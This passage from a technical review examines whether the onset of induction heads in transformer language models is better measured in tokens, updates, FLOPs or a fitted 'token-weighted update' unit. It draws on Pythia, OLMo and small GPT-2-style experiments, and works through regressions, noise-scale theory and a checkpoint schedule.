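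The exception could be due to the larger models' lower peak learning rate or to their size, and these runs do not separate the two effects. Batch size and context size cannot explain it, since they are the same for all Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the necessary heads form limits how fast a model can learn the task. They did not search for circuits in the two largest models because of the compute required, so they could not check whether the heads form late in those models.

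The main comparisons across sizes therefore each have a different weakness.

| Models | Parameters | Tokens per update | What else changes with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues | 13M to 13B | 1.05 million at first | Tokens per update, in the two largest after update 2,048 |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 2.1 million | Peak learning rate |
| GPT-2-style models of Aoyama and colleagues | 50M to 350M | Several settings | Number of layers, from 2 to 24 |

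Token counts at a transition can also differ between models of about the same size. In Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the induction circuit formed in Pythia within the first 2.1% of training, or by 6.3 billion tokens. In OLMo, it formed by the checkpoint at 23 billion tokens. The previous listed checkpoint is at 10 billion, so the onset in OLMo probably came after at least 1.6 times as many tokens.

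The disagreement is just as large when training is measured in updates, because OLMo's checkpoint labels imply about 2.1 million tokens per update, the same as Pythia's. Measuring in FLOPs does not resolve it either, since the two models are so close in size. Something other than the amount of training must differ, and the most obvious candidate is the text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of documents, while Xu lists OLMo's training data as DCLM, a filtered web crawl.

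The detection rule may account for part of the gap. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit once its attention to the correct position reaches a fixed threshold of 50 times a baseline. Since repetition in the training text makes this attention rise more steeply, a model trained on less repetitive text would cross the threshold later.

The Pile is unusually repetitive. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often a token that recurs within 1,024 tokens is followed by the same token as before. This happened 54% of the time in the Pile, compared with 29% in FineWeb, which is a filtered web crawl like DCLM. They did not measure DCLM itself, and OLMo and Pythia also differ in architecture, so this explanation remains untested.

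None of these cases supports a general claim that token counts are unsuitable for comparing transitions across model sizes. At one batch and context size, the token count at which copying begins varies by no more than a factor of about two in most of the data, while model size varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This agreement is rough, though, and on at least one other task large models learn later than medium-sized ones.

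### Finished models plotted against FLOPs

Well-known charts of emergent abilities use training FLOPs as their horizontal axis, which may seem to conflict with the case against FLOPs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains charts of this kind. Each point is a finished model, and the score on a task stays near chance for the smaller models, then rises steeply among the larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of metrics concerns jumps like these.

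A chart of final scores against training FLOPs compares the ends of different runs, so it does not show when an ability appears within one run. When all the models train on the same number of tokens, FLOPs are roughly proportional to parameters, so the chart effectively plots scores against model size. The steep part of the curve then shows how large a model must be to acquire the ability by the end of its training.

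Suppose only models with at least a billion parameters can learn a certain task, and they all begin to learn it after 50 billion tokens. Three models train on 300 billion tokens each.

| Parameters | FLOPs at the end | Can the finished model do the task? | FLOPs at the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No | None |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Yes | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | Yes | 3 × 10²¹ |

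A chart of the finished models shows a jump between 1.8 × 10²⁰ and 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but the upper figure is not the onset point for the 10-billion-parameter model. After 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, that model has seen only 30 billion tokens, and its transition comes at 50 billion.

A chart of fully trained Pythia models would show no jump in induction heads across model sizes, because even the smallest model forms them early in its training run of 300 billion tokens.

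## Comparing runs with different batch sizes and context lengths

To separate the effects of tokens and updates, Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size and context size while keeping the model the same. They used their smallest GPT-2-style model, which has 50 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. Each run trained the model from scratch on one billion tokens from the English part of CC100, a collection of web text.

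### Two series of runs

Training a model at every combination of settings would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained two series of models. In the batch-size series, every sequence had 1,024 tokens, and the batch size doubled from one model to the next, from 4 to 512 sequences. In the context-size series, every batch had 16 sequences, and the context size doubled from one model to the next, from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

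The best head's prefix-matching score began to climb after fewer updates as batch size increased, across all eight batch sizes. The same was true as context length increased from 32 tokens upward (models with shorter contexts never formed induction heads). Measured in tokens, however, the onset came later with larger batches and longer contexts. An update on more tokens evidently brings the transition closer than an update on fewer, but not in proportion to the extra tokens.

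The two series share only one setting, a batch size of 16 with a context size of 1,024. One varies the batch size at that context size and the other varies the context size at that batch size, so they can't show whether a larger batch would help as much with short sequences.

### Onsets from three random seeds

A single run can have an unusually early or late onset by chance, so Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds. Their table of average onsets lists values such as 3.507 as numbers of updates, but these must be base-10 logarithms. On that reading, 3.507 means about 3,210 updates. If it were a natural logarithm, the onset would be at update 33, when the learning rate had hardly begun to rise.

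Here are the six averages converted to updates and then multiplied by the tokens per update. The last column gives the standard deviation across seeds as a percentage.

| Batch size | Context size | Tokens per update | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens | Variation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 20,320 | 21 million | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 6,730 | 28 million | 16% |
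| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 3,210 | 53 million | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2,870 | 94 million | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 970 | 127 million | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 | 810 | 426 million | 8% |

Batch size and context size each vary by a factor of 32 in the table, so their onset spreads are easy to compare. The ranges in brackets give the values each spread could take if the true onsets lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints.

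| What changes | Spread in updates | Spread in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 16 to 512 | 4.0 (3.2 to 4.8) | 8.1 (6.7 to 10) |
| Context size, 64 to 2,048 | 7.1 (6.4 to 10.7) | 4.5 (3.0 to 5.0) |

The onset is more stable in updates than in tokens when batch size changes, but the reverse is true when context length changes. Neither result depends on the checkpoint spacing, because the ranges in each row don't overlap. Across all six settings, the spread is 25 in updates and 20 in tokens, so neither unit would be very useful for predicting the onset.

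FLOPs do no better. Their spread equals the token spread when only batch size changes and is slightly larger when context size changes.

The size of the change in onset also varies within each series, which the spreads don't show. When the context size rises from 64 to 256, the onset changes by a factor of 1.3 in tokens and 3.0 in updates. From 256 to 1,024, the factors are almost equal, at 1.9 in tokens and 2.1 in updates. From 1,024 to 2,048, the onset changes by a factor of 1.8 in tokens and only 1.1 in updates.

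Batch size shows a similar pattern. Between batch sizes of 16 and 128, the onset changes by a factor of 2.4 in tokens and 3.3 in updates, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which unit is more stable. Between 128 and 512, it changes by a factor of 3.4 in tokens and only 1.2 in updates. These two onsets may even occur at the same update, because the onset for a batch size of 512 lies between the checkpoints at updates 763 and 954, and that interval is inside the wider one that contains the onset for a batch size of 128.

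In this model, the transition occurs at roughly the same token count across runs when updates contain a few thousand tokens, and at roughly the same update count when they contain hundreds of thousands. A comparison that covers only one end of this range could make either unit look right, depending on which end it covers.

The learning-rate schedule may have contributed to these differences. Every run had the same peak learning rate and a warm-up over the first 1% of training, which was always 10 million tokens but a different number of updates. With a context size of 64, the warm-up took about 9,800 updates, nearly half of those before the onset. With a context size of 2,048, it took about 300 of the 2,870 updates before the onset. Updates change the weights less during warm-up, which may be partly why the run with short sequences needed more of them. Aoyama and colleagues did not vary the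 schedule separately.

### Copying after 38,000 updates

Lv and colleagues found a much simpler relationship when they trained their 162-million-parameter Llama-architecture model with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. All three runs had the same initial weights and a context size of 1,024. In each run, the model developed a basic ability to pass the six-token copying test after around 38,000 updates. By then, the run with the largest batch size had processed about four times as many tokens as the run with the smallest.

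The training loss, by contrast, depended mainly on how many tokens the model had processed, whatever the batch size. At the same token count, the runs had similar losses, but those with smaller batches had made more updates and were better at copying.

Lv and colleagues compare this result to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to succeed on test examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Earlier work had found that the speed of grokking does not depend on the amount of training data, as long as the data are of the same kind. Lv and colleagues argue that copying likewise depends on the number of updates, not the number of tokens.

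The evidence is weakest for the largest batch. Lv and colleagues give the standard batch size as 64 sequences on each of eight processors. If the other two batch sizes are also per processor, 38,000 updates correspond to about 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens for the three batch sizes. The training set has only 40 billion tokens, so unless training continued beyond one pass through the data, the run with the largest batch would have ended at about update 38,100 and could not have shown a later onset. The comparison between the two smaller batches does not have this problem, but they differ only by a factor of two.

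The learning rate is also doubtful. Lv and colleagues give it as 0.1, which is 200 times the peak rate in the GPT-2-style runs. Their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves each weight by an amount close to the learning rate. Weights in a model of this kind usually start at a few hundredths, so steps of 0.1 would quickly overwhelm them. The figure is probably an error, but all three runs presumably used the same true value, so the comparison between batch sizes can still hold. However, Lv and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate makes copying appear earlier, so without the true value it is hard to compare update 38,000 with onsets from other work.

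The finding conflicts with the GPT-2-style runs less than it first seems to. If the batch sizes are per processor, the three batches contain 262,144 to 1,048,576 tokens. This overlaps with the upper end of the range Aoyama and colleagues tested, where the onset, measured in updates, also hardly changed. Both results can hold if each added sequence improves an update less as the batch grows.

The two experiments also measure different stages of learning, because models succeed on the six-token test long after their in-context learning score has settled. Lv and colleagues report that score only for the standard batch size, so their experiment does not show whether induction heads first formed at the same update in all three runs.

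### A two-billion-token peak that moved

This problem with units had already come up in research on human reading. A language model can help predict how long people spend on each word, because readers tend to slow down at words that are improbable in context. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that predictions from Pythia models of all sizes fit human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training. The fit then worsened even as the models got better at predicting text.

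The peak came at around 2 billion tokens across model sizes, but that is also about 1,000 updates in every Pythia model, so the agreement doesn't show that the token count itself matters. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the peak was tied to specialized attention heads forming, not to a fixed token count. To test this, they trained small GPT-2-style models with several batch sizes and compared them with three Pythia models.

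The peak moved with the transition on three of the four sets of reading data. In a two-layer model with a batch size of 4, induction heads appeared at about 64 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion in Pythia. At a context size of 1,024, 64 million tokens is about 15,600 updates. Induction heads therefore took about 31 times as many tokens to appear in Pythia, but about one-sixteenth as many updates.

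These factors are rough. Aoyama and Wilcox used a threshold rule and their early checkpoints were a factor of two apart, so each onset could be up to twice as early as the figure suggests. The token counts still differ by far more than this error could explain. Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that the onset depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens. They left the exact relationship to later work, which led to the two series of runs above.

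### What a longer context changes

A larger batch adds more sequences to each update. A longer context adds tokens too, but it also changes what the model can learn from each sequence. In natural text, longer sequences contain more repeated pairs of tokens (A B … A B), where copying helps predict the next token. Longer sequences also make copying harder, because the earlier A B may be further away and there are more other tokens to ignore.

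Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in CC100. In the table, frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence, and reliability is the share of repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

| Context size | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2% |
| 64 | 17% | 7% |
| 256 | 32% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 46% | 14% |
| 2,048 | 53% | 17% |

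The repetition experiment fixed the batch size and context size and used natural sequences, selected so that between 30% and 100% of them contained at least one repeated pair. Such an experiment needs short sequences, because 1,024 tokens of ordinary text almost always contain a repeated pair.

No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. At 40% and above, the rank correlation between repetition and the slope of the climb was 0.93 (1 would mean they always increase together), but the onset showed no significant trend. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the climb begins and that repetition determines how steep it is.

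This conclusion is less secure for the onset, where it rests on only seven runs. More repetition tended to go with an earlier onset (rank correlation −0.64), but a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance among so few runs. A modest effect remains possible, though the experiment rules out a strong and regular one.

Longer training does not seem to help if there is too little repetition in the data. The models with context sizes of 4, 8 and 16 never formed induction heads, and more than 95% of their training sequences contained no repeated pair. With a batch size of 16, one billion tokens is about 4 million updates at a context size of 16 and 16 million at a context size of 4. The longest of these runs had almost 800 times as many updates as the model with a context size of 64 needed to reach its onset.

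### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the minimum by training 60 models on artificial text with a context size of 64. They generated the text from the statistics of token pairs in CC100 but set the frequency and reliability of repetition themselves. Heads formed when both were high enough. The approximate boundary, where the fitted prefix-matching score is 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

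Reliability matters more than frequency, because copying the token that followed last time is a good strategy only if it is usually right. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, although repeated pairs make up 9% of the text in both cases.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. At a context size of 64, CC100 has a frequency of 0.17, and by the formula, induction heads would need a reliability of 0.30 to form. They form even though the measured average is only 0.07, possibly because repetition is spread evenly over all tokens in the artificial text but not in natural text. In natural text, a name or technical phrase may recur almost word for word while "the" is followed by something new each time, so some patterns can be very reliable even when the average is low.

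These 60 runs show whether heads form, but Aoyama and colleagues did not use them to date the onset. The runs still show that no unit of training can predict the onset for every text, since a formula based only on batch size and context size would predict one even for text in which heads never form.

### When longer sequences delay the transition

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that longer sequences delay the transition even when training is measured in updates. They trained small transformers on a different task, associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs, such as X 4, Z 7 and Q 2, and ends with the first member of one pair, such as Z. The model has to answer with its partner, 7. An induction head can solve this task.

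They defined the onset as the point at which accuracy reaches 5%, and found that it follows

onset = 0.55 × V^0.79 × P^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs in a sequence. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the onset by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If the number of sequences per update stays the same, the onset comes about 9.5 times later in tokens, because each sequence is also about twice as long.

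Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay with a simpler model that they could analyze mathematically. It receives T random vectors of dimension d, only one of which matters for the answer. The model has to learn which position to attend to and how to transform the vector it finds there. Let w measure how far it has learned the transformation, and let a be the attention score of the relevant position minus that of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

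dw/dt ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

At first, the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what it reads and w grows slowly. The attention score cannot improve until w has risen above zero, because attending to the right vector does not help a model that has not learned to use it. After that, w and the attention score speed up each other's growth. The result is a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

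Both rates are inversely proportional to the sequence length T, so doubling T roughly doubles the length of the plateau. The recall task is more sensitive to sequence length, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together. In their runs, the two layers learned at the same time, whereas Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads develop before induction heads in a model trained on natural text.

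The contrast with language modelling comes largely from what a longer sequence adds. In the recall task, the model makes only one scored prediction per sequence, so additional pairs only add distractions. In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts every token, so doubling the sequence length doubles the number of predictions it can learn from and also adds more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harder search in most of their runs.

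Repetition within a sequence can also offset the harder search. In the simplified model, if the relevant vector appears R times, T becomes T/R in the formula for plateau length. Doubling both the sequence length and the number of copies therefore leaves the plateau length unchanged. In the recall task, repeating the relevant item within a sequence made the ability appear up to about four times sooner, even when the test sequences contained no repetition. Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent partner.

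This speed-up differs from the finding that repetition changes only the slope in natural text. The detection rule may explain part of the difference, since a steeper climb crosses a 5% threshold sooner even when the first knot stays in place. The experiments also differed because Zucchet and colleagues repeated the item that the model had to find, while Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of sequences with any repeated pair.

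The harder search may matter in language models too once the context is long enough. In another series of runs, with a batch size of 128 and context sizes from 64 to 4,096, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the onset, measured in updates, comes later again at the largest context sizes. They suggest that the benefits of extra tokens and repetition level off while the search keeps getting harder. They don't know whether this is the cause, or whether the delay would appear in other settings.

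The runs of Olsson and colleagues allow a rough comparison with the GPT-2-style model. They started with the same batch size but used a context size of 8,192 instead of 1,024. Their transitions came at about updates 2,400 to 4,800, compared with update 970 for the GPT-2-style model. The delay is consistent with a longer context making the search harder, but the runs also differed in metric, training text and learning-rate schedule. The learning-rate warm-up alone took about 1,400 updates in Olsson and colleagues' small models.

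## Fitting a combined unit from batch size and context length

In the two series of runs, larger updates brought the onset forward when training was measured in updates and pushed it back when measured in tokens. A unit somewhere between the two might therefore stay put. Updates and tokens both belong to the family

unit = U × B^b × C^c

The unit is the number of updates when b = c = 0 and the number of tokens when b = c = 1. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the exponents b and c that bring the onsets of all their runs closest together.

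### The regression, step by step

The method assumes a power law, so doubling the batch size always multiplies the onset by the same factor, whether the batch grows from 4 to 8 or from 256 to 512. The same is true of context length.

1. Collect the onsets. For each of the 35 models, take the first knot of the three-line fit to the prefix-matching curve, in updates. Leave out the runs with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, which have no onset.
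2. Take the natural logarithm of the onset, the batch size, the context size and the number of parameters. A power law becomes a straight line in logarithms.
3. Fit the line by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. Because the errors are in logarithms, an onset at twice the predicted update counts as much as an onset at half of it.
4. Drop the size term, since its coefficient is close to zero, and fit again. The batch exponent changes only from −0.3683 to −0.3689 and the context exponent from −0.6149 to −0.6155.
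5. Hold out seven models at a time and predict their onsets from the other 28, as in the test of the size term.

The 50-million-parameter model has 17 different settings across the two series, but the paper counts 18. The setting that appears in both series therefore seems to be included twice in the regression.

The result is

log U = 13.26 − 0.37 log B − 0.62 log C

or, without the logarithms,

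U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26, about 574,000, is the formula's predicted onset for a batch of one sequence containing one token, although a model could not learn to copy from such data. The constant's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 240,000 to 1.4 million. Predictions within the tested range are more precise because errors in the constant and the exponents largely cancel there.

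Multiplying both sides by B × C turns the formula into a prediction in tokens:

N = U × B × C = e^13.26 × B^(1 − 0.37) × C^(1 − 0.62) = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The two forms make the same prediction, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

| Change | Updates at onset | Tokens at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size doubles | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Context size doubles | 35% fewer | 30% more |

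### Token-weighted updates

Moving B and C to the other side of the formula gives

U × B^0.37 × C^0.62 = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

Aoyama and colleagues call the left-hand side the number of token-weighted updates. An update with more tokens counts for more, but less than proportionally. Doubling the batch size makes each update count 1.29 times as much, and doubling the context length makes it count 1.54 times as much.

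For example, at a context size of 1,024, an update with a batch size of 16 counts as about 205 token-weighted updates. An update with a batch size of 512 counts as about 739, or 3.6 times as much, although it contains 32 times as many tokens. Dividing 574,000 by these weights gives predicted onsets near update 2,800 for the smaller batch size and update 780 for the larger one.

If the formula were exact, every run would begin its transition at 574,000 token-weighted updates, and the onset spread would be 1. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average onsets in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three random seeds.

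| Batch size | Context size | Measured onset (updates) | Predicted onset (updates) | Measured onset (token-weighted updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,320 | 15,600 | 747,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 6,600 | 584,000 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 2,800 | 659,000 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 1,820 | 905,000 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 430,000 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 601,000 |

Across these settings, the onset spread is 25 in updates, 20 in tokens and 2.1 in token-weighted updates. Some of this improvement comes from fitting the exponents partly to the same runs, since one of the three seeds at each setting belongs to the original series, which supplied onsets for the regression.

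The remaining factor of 2.1 is too large to be chance variation between seeds, which is 2% to 16% at each setting. Checkpoint spacing explains the error at a batch size of 128, where the predicted and measured onsets fall between the same two checkpoints. It does not explain the largest error, at a context size of 2,048, where the predicted onset is update 1,820 but the measured onset lies between updates 2,747 and 3,052.

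### Predicting one onset by hand

Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048 are 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, so the powers are easy to work out:

1,024^0.37 = 2^3.7 ≈ 13.0

2,048^0.62 = 2^6.82 ≈ 113

U ≈ 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390

The unrounded coefficients give 409, so the transition should begin near update 400. At 2,097,152 tokens per update, this is about 0.8 billion tokens.

Six Pythia models were among the 35 in the regression, so the calculation is not a forecast of unseen runs. But Xu measured induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model separately, by dividing a head's attention to the correct token by a baseline. For the head that was strongest at the end of training, this ratio was 0.2 at update 256 and 3.9 at update 512. By update 1,000, the model's strongest head had reached 125.

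A ratio of 3.9 is small but already above the noise. When Xu measured attention to random positions at update 1,000, 99% of the ratios were below about 1.5. The climb therefore seems to have begun by update 512, as the formula predicts, with most of it coming later. Xu's checkpoints can't locate the onset more precisely.

### From a prediction to a checkpoint schedule

Researchers can use a prediction made before training to choose where to save checkpoints close enough together to measure the onset. In the six settings above, the measured onset was between 0.75 and 1.6 times the prediction, so a factor of two either way is a reasonable margin of error. For Pythia's settings, that range runs from update 200 to update 800.

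The saved range should be wider still, because the three-line fit needs some of the flat part before the climb and some of the climb itself. One possible schedule is this:

| Updates | Save every |
|---|---|
| 50 to 200 | 50 updates |
| 200 to 400 | 25 updates |
| 400 to 800 | 50 updates |
| 800 to 1,600 | 200 updates |

This takes 24 checkpoints. Between updates 200 and 800, the gap between consecutive checkpoints is at most 12.5% of the earlier one's update number, so if two runs had onsets in this range that differed by much more than 12.5%, the difference would be visible in the checkpoints. The published Pythia models have only two checkpoints in that range, at updates 256 and 512.

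For another run, one would calculate U and scale the schedule in proportion. For example, with a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, the predicted onset is near update 1,300, so every number in the schedule would be about three times as large. The regular checkpoints later in training can cover the plateau.

### How good is the fit?

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.986 between the predicted and observed token counts at onset. They calculated it on runs used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts new runs. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor also leaves r unchanged, so the correlation would be just as high if the formula placed every onset at twice the observed token count.

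A wide range of settings also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Updates in the regression contain between 512 and about 2.1 million tokens, a factor of about 4,100, or 3.6 orders of magnitude (the paper states five).

The held-out runs are a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues measured the accuracy of these predictions as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

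where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average onset for every held-out run. For prefix matching, the five rounds gave values from 0.77 to 0.93. Leaving out different runs changed the batch exponent only between −0.35 and −0.40, but the context exponent ranged from −0.54 to −0.65.

Even these tests can be easier than forecasting a new run. For example, a held-out Pythia model is easy to predict if other Pythia models, which share its settings, remain in the fit. Holding out every run at a given setting would test the formula more strictly.

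The exponents also depend on which metric defines the onset. The last column of this table gives the predicted onset for Pythia's settings, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Metric | Batch exponent | Context exponent | Predicted onset for Pythia (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.37 | −0.62 | 410 |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | 430 |
| Mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 320 |
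| Recall accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | 450 |

The four predictions for Pythia are fairly close, but they would differ more at other settings because the exponents are not the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the batch exponent do not overlap between prefix matching and recall accuracy. Doubling the context size raises the token count at onset by 30% when onset is measured by prefix matching, but by only 15% when it is measured by recall accuracy. A token-weighted update is therefore a slightly different unit for each metric, and anyone who reports one needs to state the exponents.

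Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to only the six repeated settings, once for each seed. The average batch exponent was −0.47 and the average context exponent was −0.59. The batch exponent's standard deviation across seeds was only 0.026, so variation between seeds can hardly explain why the main regression gave −0.37.

The choice of settings is a more likely reason. The six settings include no batch smaller than 16 and only the smallest model. If the strength of the batch size effect varies across the range, the fitted exponent will depend on which runs are included. The new exponents reduce the spread across the six settings only from 2.1 to 1.7, even though they were fitted to these settings alone.

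### The square-root formula of the first version

The first version of the work appeared in November 2025. Its training data consisted of ten passes over 100 million tokens, whereas the current version uses a single pass over one billion. The abstract of *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, as the earlier version was called, already promised "a simple equation combining batch size and context size", but the equation was different:

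U = T / √(B × C)

The regression gave exponents of −0.51 for batch size and −0.56 for context size, and Aoyama and colleagues rounded both to −0.5 to make the formula easier to read. The corresponding unit, U × √(B × C), equals √(U × N), the geometric mean of the number of updates and the number of tokens.

This simpler unit does at least as well on the six repeated settings, with an onset spread of 1.9. Those runs can't show that the newer exponents are better, and a fit to those runs alone gives exponents closer to the old ones.

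The first version gives the constant T as 750,000 in one place and as 10^5.7, about 501,000, in another. The larger value roughly matches the fitted intercept of 13.5, since e^13.5 is about 730,000, but that intercept was fitted together with the unrounded exponents. With rounded exponents, the smaller value fits better, because the six settings give an average T of about 480,000. For Pythia's settings, the larger value predicts an onset near update 520, and the smaller value predicts one near update 350.

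A February 2026 preprint also kept the figure of 750,000 alongside the new intercept of 13.26. But e^13.26 is 574,000, so combining 750,000 with the new exponents places every onset about 30% too late. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 omits 750,000 and gives only e^13.26.

### Does one exponent hold everywhere?

Two runs that differ only in batch size are enough to calculate an exponent:

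local exponent = log(U₂ / U₁) / log(B₂ / B₁)

A value of 0 means the onset stays at the same update, and −1 means it stays at the same token count. Under a power law, every pair of runs would give the same value apart from measurement error. The table gives the values calculated from the average onsets, including those calculated in the same way for context size. The last column shows the possible values if each onset can lie anywhere between its neighbouring checkpoints.

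| Change | Local exponent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 16 to 128 | −0.58 | −0.75 to −0.33 |
| Batch size, 128 to 512 | −0.13 | −0.50 to 0.16 |
| Context size, 64 to 256 | −0.80 | −1.29 to −0.71 |
| Context size, 256 to 1,024 | −0.53 | −0.63 to −0.21 |
| Context size, 1,024 to 2,048 | −0.16 | −0.42 to 0 |

Both exponents move towards 0 as updates get larger. The fitted values of −0.37 and −0.62 average over this change, so they understate the effect of adding tokens to small updates and overstate it for large ones.

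The power law fails for context length, because no single exponent fits all three ranges even after allowing for the checkpoint spacing. The evidence against it is weaker for batch size. The two batch ranges overlap, and an exponent of −0.37 fits both if the onset at a batch size of 128 came a little before update 1,526 rather than near update 970. A weaker effect at large batch sizes is plausible, as expected beyond a critical batch size, but these six settings do not prove it.

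The difference matters for forecasts. Pythia's settings are one doubling of batch size and one doubling of context size beyond the largest setting in the table of onsets, 512 by 1,024. Starting from the onset measured there, update 810, and applying the last local exponent for each variable gives

810 × 2^(−0.13) × 2^(−0.16) ≈ 660

This is about 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 0.8 billion from the fitted formula. Xu's measurements fit 0.8 billion slightly better, since attention to the correct token was already above the noise at update 512, but 1.4 billion is still within the factor-of-two margin of the checkpoint schedule.

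### Very long contexts

A formula with a negative context exponent always predicts fewer updates for a longer context. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of later onsets at their largest context sizes, which such a formula cannot reproduce. They warn that the formula may mainly describe shorter contexts.

The formula can be far off outside the range it was fitted to. For the models of Olsson and colleagues, with a batch size of 128 and a context size of 8,192, it predicts an onset near update 360, or about 0.4 billion tokens. The transitions occurred at roughly 7 to 13 times that many tokens.

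The long context may not be the only reason for the gap. The formula has no term for the learning rate, and the long warm-up in Olsson and colleagues' small models could easily have delayed an onset predicted for update 360.

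## Why batch size and learning rate change what an update is worth

The fitted power law describes how far the onset moves when batch size changes, but it does not explain why, and under it, every doubling has the same effect. A theory of noise in training offers an explanation and predicts that batch size should matter less as batches grow, as it does in the measured onsets.

### Signal and noise in one update

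The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer uses one batch to estimate the gradient of the average loss over all the training text. Different sequences give different gradients, so the estimate contains a random error called gradient noise.

Larger batches average out more noise. Suppose the true slope for one weight is 1, and the slopes from individual sequences scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single sequence gives a slope with the wrong sign almost half the time. Averaging 100 sequences reduces the standard deviation to 1, as large as the true slope. With 10,000 sequences it falls to 0.1, and doubling the batch would hardly improve the estimate.

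McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this noise costs. If the optimizer takes a step of size ε along the batch gradient, the loss falls on average by about

ε|G|² − ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) / B)

where G is the true gradient, H is the matrix of curvatures of the loss, and Σ is the covariance of the gradients from single sequences. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and part of it comes from noise that pushes the weights in useless directions. Only that part depends on the batch size.

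The step size that makes the fall as large as possible, and the fall it achieves, are

best step = ε_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

best fall = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

Here ε_max and ΔL_max are the best step size and the largest fall in loss without noise. The noise scale, B_noise, is tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. When the batch size equals the noise scale, an update lowers the loss half as much as a noiseless update would. If the curvature is the same in all directions, the noise scale is the variance of the gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio is 100 in the example above.

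### From one update to a whole run

An update with batch size B does 1 / (1 + B_noise / B) of the work of a noiseless update, so it takes 1 + B_noise / B of them to do the same work. Adding this up over all the updates needed to reach a goal gives

U = U_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where U_min is the number of updates a run would need without noise and B_crit, the critical batch size, is the average noise scale on the way to the goal. Multiplying by the batch and context sizes gives the token count:

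N = U_min × C × (B + B_crit)

The table shows an invented case with U_min = 1,000 and B_crit = 64.

| Batch size | Updates | Sequences processed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17,000 | 68,000 |
| 8 | 9,000 | 72,000 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| 1,024 | 1,063 | 1,088,000 |
| 2,048 | 1,031 | 2,112,000 |

Doubling the batch from 4 to 8 nearly halves the number of updates and leaves the token count almost unchanged. Doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 reduces the number of updates by only 3% and nearly doubles the token count. At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens.

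In this theory, the local exponent is −B_crit / (B + B_crit), whereas it would be constant under a power law. It is near −1 for very small batches, −0.5 at the critical batch size and near 0 for very large batches.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, game-playing systems and a language model, choosing the best learning rate separately for each batch size. The formula fitted most runs well. Their language model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Its critical batch size grew from about 700 tokens early in training to about 100,000. Three LSTMs of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss. If transformers behave likewise, this may help explain why model size has so little effect on the onset of induction heads.

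### Applying the formula to induction heads

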